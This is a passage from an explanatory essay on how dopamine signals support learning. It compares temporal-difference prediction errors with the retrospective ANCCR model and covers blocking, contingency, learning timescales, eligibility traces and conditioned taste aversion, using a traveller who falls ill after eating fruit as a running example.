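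Waelti and colleagues (2001) put the theory to a harder test by recording dopamine neurons in monkeys during a blocking experiment, in which a second cue is added to one that already predicts a reward. If the neurons responded only to reward itself, they should have kept firing when the reward came. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) cites recordings of this kind in which the neurons responded little or not at all to the predicted reward. The monkeys' failure to learn about the blocked cue was therefore accompanied by a weak or absent dopamine signal, as the theory predicts.

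But the missing signal might have been a by-product of whatever prevented the learning. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that almost all the evidence was correlational until optogenetics let researchers control dopamine neurons directly and with precise timing.

### Undoing blocking with light

Steinberg and colleagues tested whether rats would learn about a blocked cue if the missing dopamine signal were put back. They trained rats to put their heads into a port for sugar water during a 30-second sound. They then added a visual cue to the sound and gave the same sugar water. The next day they presented the visual cue alone, without sugar water, and measured how much more time the rats spent in the port during the cue than just before it.

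Blocking occurred as expected. Rats that already knew the sound spent less time in the port during the visual cue than control rats, whose visual cue had been paired with a different, unfamiliar sound.

The main experiment appears, from the reported statistics, to have used 28 rats, all given the training that normally produces blocking. In one group, Steinberg and colleagues used one second of light, at 20 pulses per second, to activate dopamine neurons on one side of the midbrain when the sugar water arrived. A second group got the same stimulation between trials. The third group got the light with the sugar water but lacked the gene that makes the neurons respond to it.

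When the visual cue first appeared alone, the rats that had received effective stimulation with the sugar water spent more time in the port than either control group. The comparison with the second control group shows that the extra dopamine activity had to come at the right moment. But the effect was brief. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference between the groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

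A larger meal also undoes blocking, so the stimulation might have worked by making the sugar water more rewarding. But when Steinberg and colleagues stimulated the neurons while rats drank one of two flavours that they liked equally, the rats' preference didn't change, which makes this explanation less likely. A further test would be to stimulate the neurons from the first day of training. If the stimulation acts as an extra reward, rats should come to expect it, so it would no longer undo blocking later, whereas an artificial error should still undo it.

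They also tested the opposite case, in which dopamine neurons would normally fire less, by replacing the sugar water with plain water. Most rats soon lost interest in the port, but those that received stimulation with the water mostly kept visiting it. The next day, without stimulation, the previously stimulated rats spent no more time in the port than the others, but they still entered it sooner after the sound began.

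These experiments show that a burst of dopamine activity can cause learning, but they don't show that the natural dip matters too. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (Long and Masmanidis, 2025) describes a test of this by Chang and colleagues, who briefly inhibited dopamine neurons when rats received a reward. The rats' later behaviour changed as though the reward had been worse than expected.

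### What a single number cannot tell

Schultz and colleagues recognised that an animal trained by a single number might learn the wrong thing, such as approaching food when thirsty. They suggested that other parts of the brain identify the reward and its physical features, while dopamine supplies the prediction error.

They also argued that the error should mainly reach the areas that made the prediction, so that one area doesn't have to change because of another's wrong prediction. Local activity in the cortex may make nearby dopamine terminals more sensitive, and they cited some evidence for this. This would narrow down where the credit goes, but it wouldn't separate the fruit from the spice if the traveller's brain represented both in the same area at the same time.

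Later experiments raised a different problem, because dopamine turned out to do several things that a single error in predicted reward doesn't explain.

### Responses to threat

Pain should produce a negative error, because it is worse than no pain. Many dopamine neurons fire less when something unpleasant happens, but some fire more, and the response depends on which part of the striatum they connect to. *What does dopamine mean?* (Berke, 2018) describes recordings in which brief, unexpected shocks reduced activity in dopamine neurons connecting to the inner part of the upper striatum and increased it in those connecting to the outer part.

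Schultz (2019), in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, reviews similar responses in the tail of the striatum and part of the *nucleus accumbens*, a region at the bottom of the striatum. Air puffs, loud sounds and foot shocks increased the activity of dopamine neurons that connect to these areas. Bitter quinine did not, although animals dislike it, and reward had little effect. Artificially activating the dopamine fibres in the tail made animals avoid things.

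Schultz defends the prediction-error account by dividing the dopamine response into two parts. The brain detects a stimulus before it has worked out its value, and dopamine neurons respond first to the stimulus's physical impact, for a few tens or hundreds of milliseconds, and then to its value. A loud sound or a shock would therefore produce a burst because it is intense, while quinine would not, because it is unpleasant without being intense. Some later bursts could also be responses to relief, which is rewarding.

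This defence doesn't easily explain one result from the nucleus accumbens, where the response to the shock moved to the cue that predicted it, although the cue was no more intense than before. Schultz suggests that the cue may have become surprising or noticeable in its own right, but he accepts that these neurons might really respond to threats. Even if they do, they don't signal a full prediction error, because leaving out an expected shock didn't reduce their activity. They also differ in chemistry and connections from the much more numerous neurons that respond to reward.

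Schultz's defence is convincing for most dopamine neurons, but physical impact alone doesn't easily explain the avoidance caused by stimulating the tail. If the neurons involved do form a separate threat system, their response to shocks but not quinine suggests that it might help the traveller learn about hot stoves but little about bad fruit.

Separate systems would suit Byrnes better than a single error does, since each of his trained predictors needs its own training signal.

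### Learning about events that carry no reward

The traveller can learn that the smell of baking comes from a particular street before she has any use for the information. If she later becomes hungry, the street becomes worth visiting. Psychologists study this kind of learning with *sensory preconditioning*. An animal first learns that one neutral event follows another, such as a click following a light. The experimenter then pairs the click with food, and afterwards tests whether the animal expects food when it sees the light.

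According to Schultz, dopamine neurons respond to the first cue in such a test, a light, although it has never come with a reward. This fits a reward prediction error if the brain can work out that the light leads to a click and the click leads to food. The brain then uses a model of the world to make the prediction, but the error is still about reward.

Sharpe and colleagues (2017) showed that dopamine also matters while animals are learning to link two neutral events, before either is connected with food. A cue that already predicted a neutral event blocked learning about a second cue presented with the first. Activating dopamine neurons restored that learning, as it had with sugar water. Suppressing the neurons at the transition from one neutral event to the next kept the rats from learning the link normally.

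An error in predicted reward should be zero at that stage, because the rats had no reason to expect food from any of these events. Dudhabhate and Costa list this finding among the strongest challenges to the standard theory and think it may require a different one. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* adds three experiments in which researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned relationships between events. The rats associated the earlier cues with what came next, whether or not it was a reward, but the cues didn't become valuable in themselves.

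Given these results, the rats in Steinberg and colleagues' experiment may have learned "this visual cue means sugar water" rather than "this visual cue is good". Either association would send a rat to the port, but only the first would let it change its response to the cue if sugar water later made it ill.

Schultz counters that dopamine responses to neutral events aren't full prediction errors. In one experiment, monkeys received juice on 75 per cent of trials, and their dopamine neurons fired less when the juice failed to arrive. When the monkeys instead saw an unrewarded picture on 75 per cent of trials, firing didn't dip when the picture failed to appear. An unexpected picture did increase firing, which Schultz attributes to surprise. When monkeys could get either of two juices, the error matched how much they preferred one to the other.

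This is good evidence that the neurons respond differently to juice and pictures, but it doesn't explain why suppressing them stopped rats from linking two neutral events. The more promising defence keeps the idea that dopamine carries prediction errors, but allows them to concern what happens next as well as how good it is, perhaps with different neurons responding to different features. On this view, blocking is a general feature of how the brain builds its world-model, and cues compete to predict sights and sounds as well as food.

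### Learning or moving

Dopamine also affects what an animal is doing now. Berke describes rats that lost their dopamine pathways and no longer made the effort to get food, but still ate it with signs of enjoyment when someone put it in their mouths. In healthy rats, dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens rises as they approach a reward and peaks as they get it, even if nothing surprising happens on the way. Berke and his colleagues found that the dopamine level closely followed value, meaning the expected reward discounted by the time needed to reach it. Activating dopamine neurons also made rats more likely to start working for a reward. This effect appeared within a couple of hundred milliseconds, too soon to depend on the outcome of that attempt.

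Berke warns that a common way of analysing dopamine release can make a value signal look like a prediction error. Researchers often subtract the dopamine level measured earlier in the same trial. Suppose a cue raises dopamine to 10, from 8 if the rat already expected a reward and from 4 if it didn't. After subtraction, the responses are 2 and 6, so dopamine seems to respond less when the reward was expected, although it reached the same level both times.

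Berke doesn't dispute that the firing of many dopamine neurons resembles a prediction error. He proposes that their terminals in the striatum can also release dopamine under local control, and that this release conveys whether it is worth spending energy, attention or time. A pause of about 150 milliseconds in nearby cells that release acetylcholine might switch the striatum into a state in which dopamine causes learning. He calls this idea speculative and incomplete.

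Defenders of the error account explain the gradual rise differently. If the brain's estimate of value climbs more and more steeply near the goal, each step increases the estimate by more than the last, so the error grows. Estimates of 1, 4, 9 and 16, for example, increase by 3, 5 and 7. But learning would normally correct the estimates until the errors disappeared, so this explanation works only if something prevents that.

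Long and Masmanidis offer a broader defence, arguing that dopamine mainly drives learning and has only a small direct effect on movement. They say many experiments activated dopamine neurons too strongly. Coddington and Dudman found in 2018 that stimulation made mice move only when its effect was about five times that of a natural reward. Stimulation at natural levels still made the mice prefer the place where they had received it.

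Long and Masmanidis also cite Lee and colleagues (2020), who inhibited dopamine neurons at different moments in mice that had learned to lick in anticipation of a reward. Inhibition just after the reward greatly reduced this licking, as one would expect if the mice were learning that the cue had lost its value. Inhibition before the reward, when the mice began to lick, had a modest effect in one midbrain area and no significant effect in another. Inhibiting a part of the cortex involved in movement had a larger effect before the reward than after it.

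This comparison is stronger evidence than a correlation between dopamine and movement, but it doesn't rule out a direct effect. Other researchers have changed animals' movements by inhibiting dopamine neurons, and overstimulation can't explain those changes. Long and Masmanidis accept this and agree that some specialised neurons might mainly affect movement.

In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) used data and computer models to analyse existing ideas about how animals come to respond to a cue. They concluded that the prediction error plays both roles, changing what an animal learns and directly affecting how strongly it responds. If they are right, an animal's eagerness to approach a cue is an imperfect measure of how much credit the cue has gained. This problem probably doesn't affect Steinberg and colleagues'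 main result, because they stimulated the rats during training and tested them a day later without stimulation, so the groups must have differed in what they had learned.

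## Does the brain learn forward from cues or backward from outcomes?

Temporal-difference learning works forward from cues to what will follow them. When the traveller's stomach hurts, she seems to work backward from the pain, trying to remember what came before it. Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that the brain learns about rewards mainly this way, and that dopamine signals which events are worth tracing back to a cause.

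### Two questions about the same lunches

Suppose the traveller stays for 100 days, eats the fruit at 20 lunches and falls ill on five afternoons.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| No fruit | 1 | 79 | 80 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The forward, or *prospective*, question is how likely she is to fall ill if she eats the fruit. The answer is 4 in 20, or 20 per cent. The backward, or *retrospective*, question is how likely it is that she ate the fruit, given that she is ill. That is 4 in 5, or 80 per cent. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

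P(ill | fruit) = P(fruit | ill) × P(ill) / P(fruit) = 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.2

Neither percentage shows on its own whether the fruit matters. If she drinks water with every lunch, she drank water before every illness, but also before every healthy afternoon. Measures of *contingency* therefore subtract a baseline. The usual forward measure is the chance of illness with the fruit minus the chance without it, 4/20 − 1/80, or about 0.19. A backward measure is how often she ate the fruit before an illness minus how often she eats it overall, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For water, the same backward calculation gives 1 − 1 = 0.

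The two directions always agree on whether there is a link. Eating the fruit makes illness four times as likely as usual (20 per cent instead of 5), and being ill makes it four times as likely that she ate the fruit (80 per cent instead of 20). They differ in when the brain learns and what it stores. A forward learner checks a prediction after each of the 20 fruit lunches and after every other cue, while a backward learner searches for a cause only on the five afternoons when she is ill. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that learning backward is much less demanding when there are many cues. The difference in effort is smaller than it looks, because a backward learner still has to track how often she eats the fruit overall, and how often she encounters everything else she might blame.

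### A search that starts with the reward

Jeong and colleagues call their model *ANCCR* (pronounced "anchor"), which stands for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". In this model, each event leaves an *eligibility trace*, a mark that fades with time. When something meaningful happens, such as food arriving, the brain checks how strong the trace of each earlier event still is. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, a later paper on the same model, gives the calculation for a cue c and a reward r, which in simpler notation is:

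At each reward: M_cr ← M_cr + α(E_c − M_cr)

All the time: M_c ← M_c + α₀(E_c − M_c)

Backward contingency = M_cr − M_c

E_c is the current strength of the cue's trace. M_cr is its running average over the moments when rewards arrive, M_c is its running average over all moments, and α and α₀ are learning rates. Suppose the trace of a tone averages 0.7 when food arrives and 0.1 overall. The difference of 0.6 means that the tone comes before food more often than it would by chance. The trace of a fan's hum might average 0.5 in both cases, so the hum gets no credit for the food.

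An animal that hears the tone needs to know whether food is coming, so the model next uses Bayes' rule to turn the backward association into a forward prediction. When the overall contingency passes a threshold, the animal adds "the tone causes food" to its map of the world. The animal learns how long the food takes to arrive only after it has added this link.

The tone is now meaningful too, so the brain starts looking for its cause. According to Jeong and colleagues, dopamine signals that an event has become worth explaining in this way. In their model, the traveller's brain would first link the stomach pain to the queasiness before it, then look for what came before the queasiness, and so might trace the pain back to lunch.

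In ordinary experiments, ANCCR is hard to tell apart from temporal-difference learning. It produces dopamine responses like those Schultz recorded in monkeys. In simulations, it reproduces both blocking and the way Steinberg and colleagues undid it by activating dopamine neurons. The classic evidence for prediction errors therefore fits both theories.

### Eleven tests

Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the theories make different predictions. They measured dopamine release in the core of the mouse nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for the prediction-error theory is strongest. The main comparisons were:

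| What the mice experienced | Prediction of standard temporal-difference learning | Prediction of ANCCR | Dopamine response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their first drops of sugar water, at random times | Shrinks slightly with experience | Grows | Grew |
| A drop after an unusually long wait | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| A longer delay between tone and reward (9 seconds instead of 3) | Response to tone shrinks | Little change | No significant change |
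| The tone without any reward | Response to tone disappears as licking stops | Outlasts the licking | Outlasted the licking |
| A second cue during the wait for the first reward | Negative | Positive but weaker | Positive but weaker |
| Two cues in a row, then a reward | Grows first for the later cue | Grows for both together at first | Grew for both together at first |

In the simplest experiment, eight mice that had never been in an experiment before got drops of sugar water at random times, every 12 seconds on average. The first drop should have been the most surprising, yet the dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the start, so they were probably not just slowly discovering that sugar is good. In ANCCR, the response starts low because the animal has little memory of earlier drops to compare with the new one.

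The dopamine response and anticipatory licking also developed at different times. When a tone came three seconds before sugar water, one mouse showed a dopamine response to the tone by day 4 but didn't lick in anticipation until day 12. If dopamine signals a prediction error, it should change the value that drives licking, so the dopamine response and licking should develop together. ANCCR allows for a gap because behaviour changes only after the contingency passes the threshold.

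In another test, Jeong and colleagues suppressed dopamine neurons from the second of two cues until the reward. Standard temporal-difference learning depends on the dopamine signal at the second cue to pass value back to the first, so their simulation of it predicted that the mice wouldn't learn to lick. Every mouse learned, and dopamine came to respond to the first cue.

They also found no sign that the dopamine response moves gradually backward from the reward to the cue. Amo and colleagues had reported this shift earlier in 2022, so the result is disputed.

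Jeong and colleagues say the deeper problem is how temporal-difference learning represents time. The usual versions divide time into a series of steps, which can't easily cover both seconds and hours. They also treat each new cue as the start of a new trial, which is why a second cue during the wait counts as worse than expected. But Jeong and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every version of the theory, because a modeller can choose what the steps represent. Their own model has a similar gap, since it assumes that the animal already knows roughly how far back to look.

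### Water that comes for free

In the 1960s, Robert Rescorla showed that pairing a cue with an outcome isn't enough for learning. If shocks were just as frequent without a tone as with it, rats didn't learn to freeze when they heard the tone. Researchers now often begin with a cue that predicts a reward, then weaken the link by giving extra rewards without the cue, a method called *contingency degradation*.

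In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) used it to test ANCCR. They taught mice that water followed odour A on 75 per cent of trials and never followed odour B. Four trials in ten were blank. In the next phase, 11 mice also got water, without warning, on 75 per cent of the trials that had been blank. Another 12 got the same extra water, but always after a new odour, C.

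The contingency of odour A fell by the same amount in both groups, because water still followed it 75 per cent of the time while the chance of water on trials without it rose from zero to 50 per cent. The backward association was also the same in both groups, with odour A now coming before only half of the rewards. If either quantity determined learning, both groups should have changed in the same way.

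But only the mice that got water without warning licked less after odour A. Their dopamine response to the odour also fell sharply, while the other group's fell less. Both groups drank the same amount, so fullness doesn't explain the difference.

Qian and colleagues can explain this with temporal-difference learning if the time between trials has a value. The error when an odour appears is the value of the odour minus the value of the wait before it. Suppose the odour is worth 0.75. If the wait is worth nothing, the error is 0.75. If water may come at any moment, the wait might become worth 0.4, and the error drops to 0.35. In effect, the wait competes with the odour for credit, as the tone and the light did in Kamin's experiment. When odour C signals the extra water, the mice have less reason to expect water during the wait.

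This explanation depends on how the model represents the wait. A version that leaves it out predicts no change in either group, and a version that times it perfectly predicts a fall in both. Jeong and colleagues had complained about this kind of freedom to choose the version that fits. Qian and colleagues have a partial answer, because artificial neural networks trained with temporal-difference learning developed a representation like the one in their best model without being given it.

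In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a preprint from Namboodiri's laboratory, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) replied that the mice may have treated odours A and C as similar because both came before water. Water after odour C would then have supported the general idea that an odour comes before water, which would have protected what the mice had learned about odour A for a while. As evidence, they point out that Qian and colleagues' mice learned about the second odour unusually fast. This explanation is plausible, but ANCCR didn't originally include such a link between cues, so it had to be modified too.

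Garr, Cheng, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, found support for ANCCR in rats. When they weakened the link between one cue and its particular reward, a model based on causal relationships fitted the changes in dopamine better than a standard reinforcement-learning model. Qian and colleagues dispute the claim that temporal-difference learning can't explain such results. The rat study also shares an author with the original ANCCR paper, so it isn't fully independent support.

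### Ten times the wait, a tenth of the trials

The newest evidence is about how fast animals learn. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played mice a short tone and gave them sugar water about a second later. The groups of mice differed only in the wait between trials. Multiplying that wait by the number of trials gives the rough total times below.

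| Wait between trials | Average trials before the mice learned | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When the wait between trials was anywhere from 30 seconds to 10 minutes, the mice took about an hour and a half to learn, however many rewards they got in that time. Removing nine out of every ten trials didn't change how long they took. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials with the one-minute wait and 3.6 with the ten-minute wait. With an hour between trials, the mice learned in the fewest trials of all, but they needed more than the 1.3 the rule had predicted.

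ANCCR explains the rule with Bayes' formula, which combines the backward association, P(cue | reward), with the overall rates of rewards and cues. The brain updates the backward association only when a reward arrives, but updates the rates all the time. The calculation makes sense only if the association and the rates cover the same stretch of the past, so when rewards are ten times rarer, each one has to change the backward association ten times as much.

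Burke and colleagues tested several other explanations. Mice with one-minute waits still learned slowly when they had only six trials a day, even if they then stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes. Extra tones that predicted nothing didn't slow learning with ten-minute waits. Two extra helpings of chocolate milk between trials slowed learning only a little, to 12 trials rather than the 27 or so expected if every sweet reward counted equally. So the brain seems to keep mostly separate records for different rewards, which the traveller needs to learn about sweetness and stomach pain separately.

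With one-minute waits and a reward on only half the trials, the mice needed 45 rewards to learn, about half as many as when every tone brought a reward. This suggests that the time between rewards, not the time between tones, sets the rate of learning. The result also counts against some theories that define contingency by the information a cue gives about timing. According to Burke and colleagues, such theories predict that the number of rewards needed for learning should stay the same when half the tones go unrewarded. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* takes the same general approach as these theories and reports that dopamine changes sharply when a tone signals that rewards have become available or unavailable.

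In the mice rewarded half the time, dopamine began responding to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials, but it began dipping when a reward failed to come only after about 107. In standard temporal-difference learning, a missing reward should cause a dip as soon as the tone has positive value. A modified version that learns the timing later could explain the delay, but Burke and colleagues point out that it would then resemble ANCCR.

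They also gave a temporal-difference model a learning rate that grew with the time between rewards. The model roughly fitted the behaviour, but it still needed more total time to learn when the waits were longer. Temporal-difference theory gives no reason for such a learning rate, but ANCCR does. This is the best evidence for ANCCR so far. If the rule extends to illness, the traveller should learn more from a rare stomach ache than from one in a series. Mice do learn about shocks in a third as many trials when the shocks come a third as often, but in these experiments the outcome followed the cue by seconds, not hours.

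### Can a reward erase a memory?

If food stops following a tone, an animal soon stops responding to the tone, a process called *extinction*. But when the food returns, the animal recovers the response much faster than it first learned it, so some memory must have survived. The usual explanation is that the brain infers a new situation, in which the tone doesn't predict food, and stores a second memory for it. Models based on this idea call the inferred situation a *latent cause*.

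ANCCR can account for extinction with only one memory. No food arrives during extinction, so the brain doesn't revise its memory that the tone comes before food. The animal stops responding because the overall rate of food has fallen to zero. The memory itself weakens only when food arrives without the tone.

In their 2026 experiments, Jeong and colleagues taught mice that sugar water followed two tones, A and B, half the time. Some mice then heard only tone A, without sugar water. Others also heard tone B, which was still followed by sugar water. After both tones had gone unrewarded for a time, the sugar water returned. The first group recovered their response to tone A within a few trials. The second group took as long to relearn it as they had to learn it the first time, and 40 per cent never recovered it. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine during the rewards that followed tone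 B, the memory of tone A survived.

One latent-cause model could explain the difference between the first two groups, so Jeong and colleagues designed another test, in which mice heard tone A unrewarded for five daily sessions and then had sessions with only tone B and its rewards. A latent-cause model would have stored the memory of tone A safely during the first five sessions. But the later rewards, which came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to tone A, still slowed the recovery of that response, as ANCCR predicted. The type of neural network that Qian and colleagues had used failed to reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

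The order of events makes this experiment a strong test, but "erasure" may be too strong a word. The mice would also relearn slowly if the memory survived but they had become reluctant to trust it. Mice that had forgotten tone A should have learned about it again, yet 40 per cent never did. Jeong and colleagues suggest that these mice may have been hesitant. An earlier experiment with pigeons also found that responses could recover after a similar procedure.

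Burwell and colleagues removed the dopamine dip that occurs when an expected reward fails to come, and extinction sped up. This result also favours ANCCR, because removing the dip should have slowed extinction if the dip teaches the animal that the cue is worth less. Jeong and colleagues explain that the dip normally stops the animal from linking the cue with the reward's absence.

Standard temporal-difference learning doesn't explain the growing response to random sugar water or the effect of waiting time, and the original ANCCR doesn't explain why announcing the extra water protected odour A. Much of the evidence for ANCCR comes from the laboratory that proposed it, and other laboratories still need to repeat the experiments on waiting times and erasure. Namboodiri told Middlebrooks (2024), in *Vijay Namboodiri and Ali Mohebi on the evolving story of dopamine’s role*, that his one lecture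 on the subject for graduate students covers the older theories but not his own.

### A cause that nobody sees

When Jeong and colleagues say that an animal infers the cause of a reward, they mean that it learns what comes before the reward more often than chance. Causes have this property, but so do many things that aren't causes.

The traveller's 100 lunches could have had the same results even if the fruit were harmless. Suppose 25 of the days were hot. Heat spoils the fish she eats at her lodgings, and the fish makes her ill on one hot day in five. She also likes something refreshing in the heat, so she buys the fruit on 20 of the hot days and never on cool ones.

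| | Ill | Not ill |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, fruit | 4 | 16 |
| Hot, no fruit | 1 | 4 |
| Cool, no fruit | 0 | 75 |

These numbers add up to the same totals as before. The fruit still comes before 80 per cent of her illnesses, and illness still follows 20 per cent of the fruit lunches. But on hot days she has a one in five chance of falling ill whether or not she eats the fruit. The heat causes both the fruit lunches and the illnesses.

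Under both theories, she would blame the fruit if her brain didn't represent the heat as a possible cause. Bayes' rule wouldn't prevent this, because it only converts one correlation into another. If her brain did represent the heat, competition between cues could correct the mistake. A weight of 0.2 for the heat and zero for the fruit would predict her illnesses as well as possible, although she might need many more than five hot days without fruit to learn those weights.

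She could also experiment by eating the fruit on cool days. If she stays well, she has evidence that the fruit is safe. Eating more of it on hot days wouldn't help much, since the weather would still influence both her choice and her stomach. An action is a good test only if the hidden cause doesn't also determine when she takes it.

### Hearing a tone and producing it

In *Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006), Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues tested whether rats understand this difference. They showed rats a light, followed sometimes by a tone and sometimes by food. A rat could therefore treat the light as a common cause of the tone and the food. In the test, some rats only heard the tone. Others had a new lever that produced the tone when they pressed it.

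A rat that hears the tone could infer that the light has probably come on and that food may be coming. If the rat has just produced the tone itself, it has no reason to infer this, because its own action explains the sound. As this reasoning predicts, the rats that produced the tone looked for food less often than those that only heard it.

If the rats had only associated the tone with the light and the light with food, it shouldn't have mattered whether they produced the tone themselves. Blaisdell and colleagues also trained rats on a chain in which the tone led to the light and the light led to food. In a chain like this, the tone should lead to food even when the rats produce it, and these rats looked for food about equally often whether they had produced the tone or only heard it. The same was true when food had directly followed a sound.

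Dwyer and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in 2009, that a rat busy pressing a lever has less time to look for food. This is less convincing because rats in the control conditions also pressed a lever and still looked for food. But their expectation of food may have been strong enough to overcome the distraction, while the common-cause group's weaker expectation was not.

In 2008 Leising, Blaisdell and colleagues compared the rat's own lever press with another event that came just before the tone, and found that only the lever press reduced the rats' search for food. This fits the idea that rats treat their own actions as causes that come from outside the usual chain of events. It doesn't rule out interference, because watching or hearing something takes less effort than pressing a lever. In 2012 Kutlu and Schmajuk showed that a computer model of ordinary conditioning could also reproduce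 the difference between hearing the tone and producing it. The experiments therefore show that rats can behave as if they distinguish seeing from doing, but not that they reason about causes to do so.

Researchers agree more widely that animals track the results of their own actions. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* reviews experiments in which rodents needed parts of the prefrontal cortex and the striatum to learn how strongly an outcome depended on what they did. Similar areas respond in people, but one of them, the front of the caudate nucleus, can also be active when someone only believes that an action is having an effect. The traveller could wrongly believe that giving up the fruit had helped if she stopped eating it when the weather turned cool and then felt better.

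## Bodily consequences that arrive minutes or hours later

Many learning rules, including ANCCR's, rely on a fading eligibility trace, and some of the trace has to be left when the outcome arrives. The traveller ate the fruit at noon, and her stomach began to hurt at about five. If a trace fades exponentially, the fraction left after a time t is:

e(t) = exp(−t/τ)

Here τ, the time constant, is the time the trace takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting level. With a τ of two seconds, less than 1 per cent is left after ten seconds and about one ten-trillionth after a minute. After five hours, the fraction left starts with about 3,900 zeros after the decimal point. Yet people and other animals learn to avoid foods that made them ill hours later.

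### How long a synapse can wait

Two seconds is realistic for some synapses. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review rules in which a synapse changes in two steps. In simplified form:

de/dt = xy − e/τ

dw/dt = eM

The trace e grows when the neurons on both sides of the synapse, with activity x and y, are active together. The synapse's strength, w, changes only if a third signal M, such as dopamine, arrives while some of the trace is left.

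Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2014) measured this window in the striatum in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity*. They used light to separately control the release of two chemical messengers, glutamate and dopamine, onto the same neurons. Dopamine enlarged the spines, the tiny bumps that receive glutamate signals, only if it arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate. The window is narrow partly because enzymes in the neuron's thin outer branches quickly break down cyclic AMP, a chemical that dopamine acts through. As a result, another enzyme, *protein kinase A* (PKA), becomes active only if dopamine arrives within this window.

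Other synapses can wait longer. Gerstner and colleagues collected results from several laboratories, counting each delay from the end of the paired activity.

| Synapses | Third signal | Worked after | Failed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens | Dopamine | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Cortex (strengthening) | Noradrenaline | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Cortex (weakening) | Serotonin | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
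| Hippocampus | Dopamine | 1 minute | 30 minutes |

Gerstner and colleagues illustrate the advantage of a short window with a baby who gets hold of her bottle on the third attempt. If the trace lasted much longer than a single movement, she would learn the two failed movements almost as well as the successful one.

The same thing would happen to the traveller if her brain had a trace that faded more slowly. With a τ of five hours, 37 per cent of the trace from the fruit would be left when the pain began. But 67 per cent would be left from the tap water she drank at three, and 90 per cent from lying down on her bed at half past four, so her brain would blame the bed most.

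### Tastes for illness, lights and noises for shock

When the brain searches far into the past for a cause, it is less likely to pick the wrong one if it considers only some of what happened. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, found that rats do something like this. They gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when licked. They then made some of the rats ill with X-rays or lithium chloride and gave others electric shocks. Afterwards, they tested the cues separately, offering either sweet water without the light and noise or plain water with them.

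The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water but not the bright, noisy water. The rats that had received shocks did the opposite. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers complaining that it had too many treatments and others that it had too few. He and his colleagues then repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made the rats avoid pellets of a certain size, and illness made them avoid pellets with a certain taste.

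Rescorla and Wagner's rule can't produce this pattern, because it multiplies one learning rate for the cue, α, by another for the outcome, β. Suppose a rat learns about taste four times as fast as about noise when the outcome is illness. Its α for taste must then be four times its α for noise, so the rat should also learn about taste four times as fast as about noise when the outcome is shock. To explain the results, the rule would need a separate learning rate for each pair of cue and outcome.

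The original experiment did not rule out the possibility that illness makes rats wary of any sweet taste, whether or not they had tasted it before they fell ill. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a historical review, describes the study as a landmark that lacked important controls, which later experiments supplied. Most of those experiments came from the reviewer's own laboratory.

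In 1982 Gemberling and Domjan reported the same kind of selectivity in one-day-old rats, which linked taste with illness and texture with shock. Adult rats could have learned from earlier meals that tastes go with illness, but these rats had hardly had time to. Species also differ in which cues they link most readily with illness. In 1971 Wilcoxon and colleagues gave rats and quail blue, sour water before making them ill. The rats later avoided sour water but not blue water, while the quail avoided blue water even more than sour water. Quail rely heavily on sight to find food, so colour is a more useful clue for them.

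These assumptions concern broad classes of cue, so genes could build them in without specifying any particular food. For instance, a nausea circuit could receive most of its input from taste areas. The traveller's brain would then rule out the stall and her companion as possible causes before any learning began.

### Hours of delay and new flavours

Psychologists call this kind of learning *conditioned taste aversion*. In 1967 Smith and Roll let rats drink a sweet solution once, then exposed them to X-rays after delays of up to a day. The rats still showed some aversion when the delay was 12 hours, but not when it was 24.

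The psychologist Samuel Revusky argued that the brain can learn across such delays because few relevant events occur during them. The traveller's brain might register 1,800 features in five hours, but perhaps only four or five of them are tastes. As this explanation predicts, rats learned a weaker aversion to the first drink if they had another new drink before they fell ill.

Animals also associate illness more strongly with new flavours than with familiar ones. In 1967 Revusky and Bedarf gave rats both a familiar food and a new one before making them ill. The rats later avoided the new food more, whichever of the two they had eaten last. A trace that depended only on elapsed time would have made them avoid the last food more.

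Kalat and Rozin (1973) tested the fading-trace explanation more directly. Some rats drank a new solution half an hour before the experimenters poisoned them. Others drank it four hours before the poison and again half an hour before. The second group learned a weaker aversion, even though the second drink should have renewed the trace and made the aversion at least as strong. Kalat and Rozin concluded that in the hours after the first drink these rats had been learning that the solution was safe. A simpler possibility is that it was no longer new to them. Either way, a fading trace can't be the only reason longer delays produce weaker aversions.

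### An illness signal that brings back the flavour

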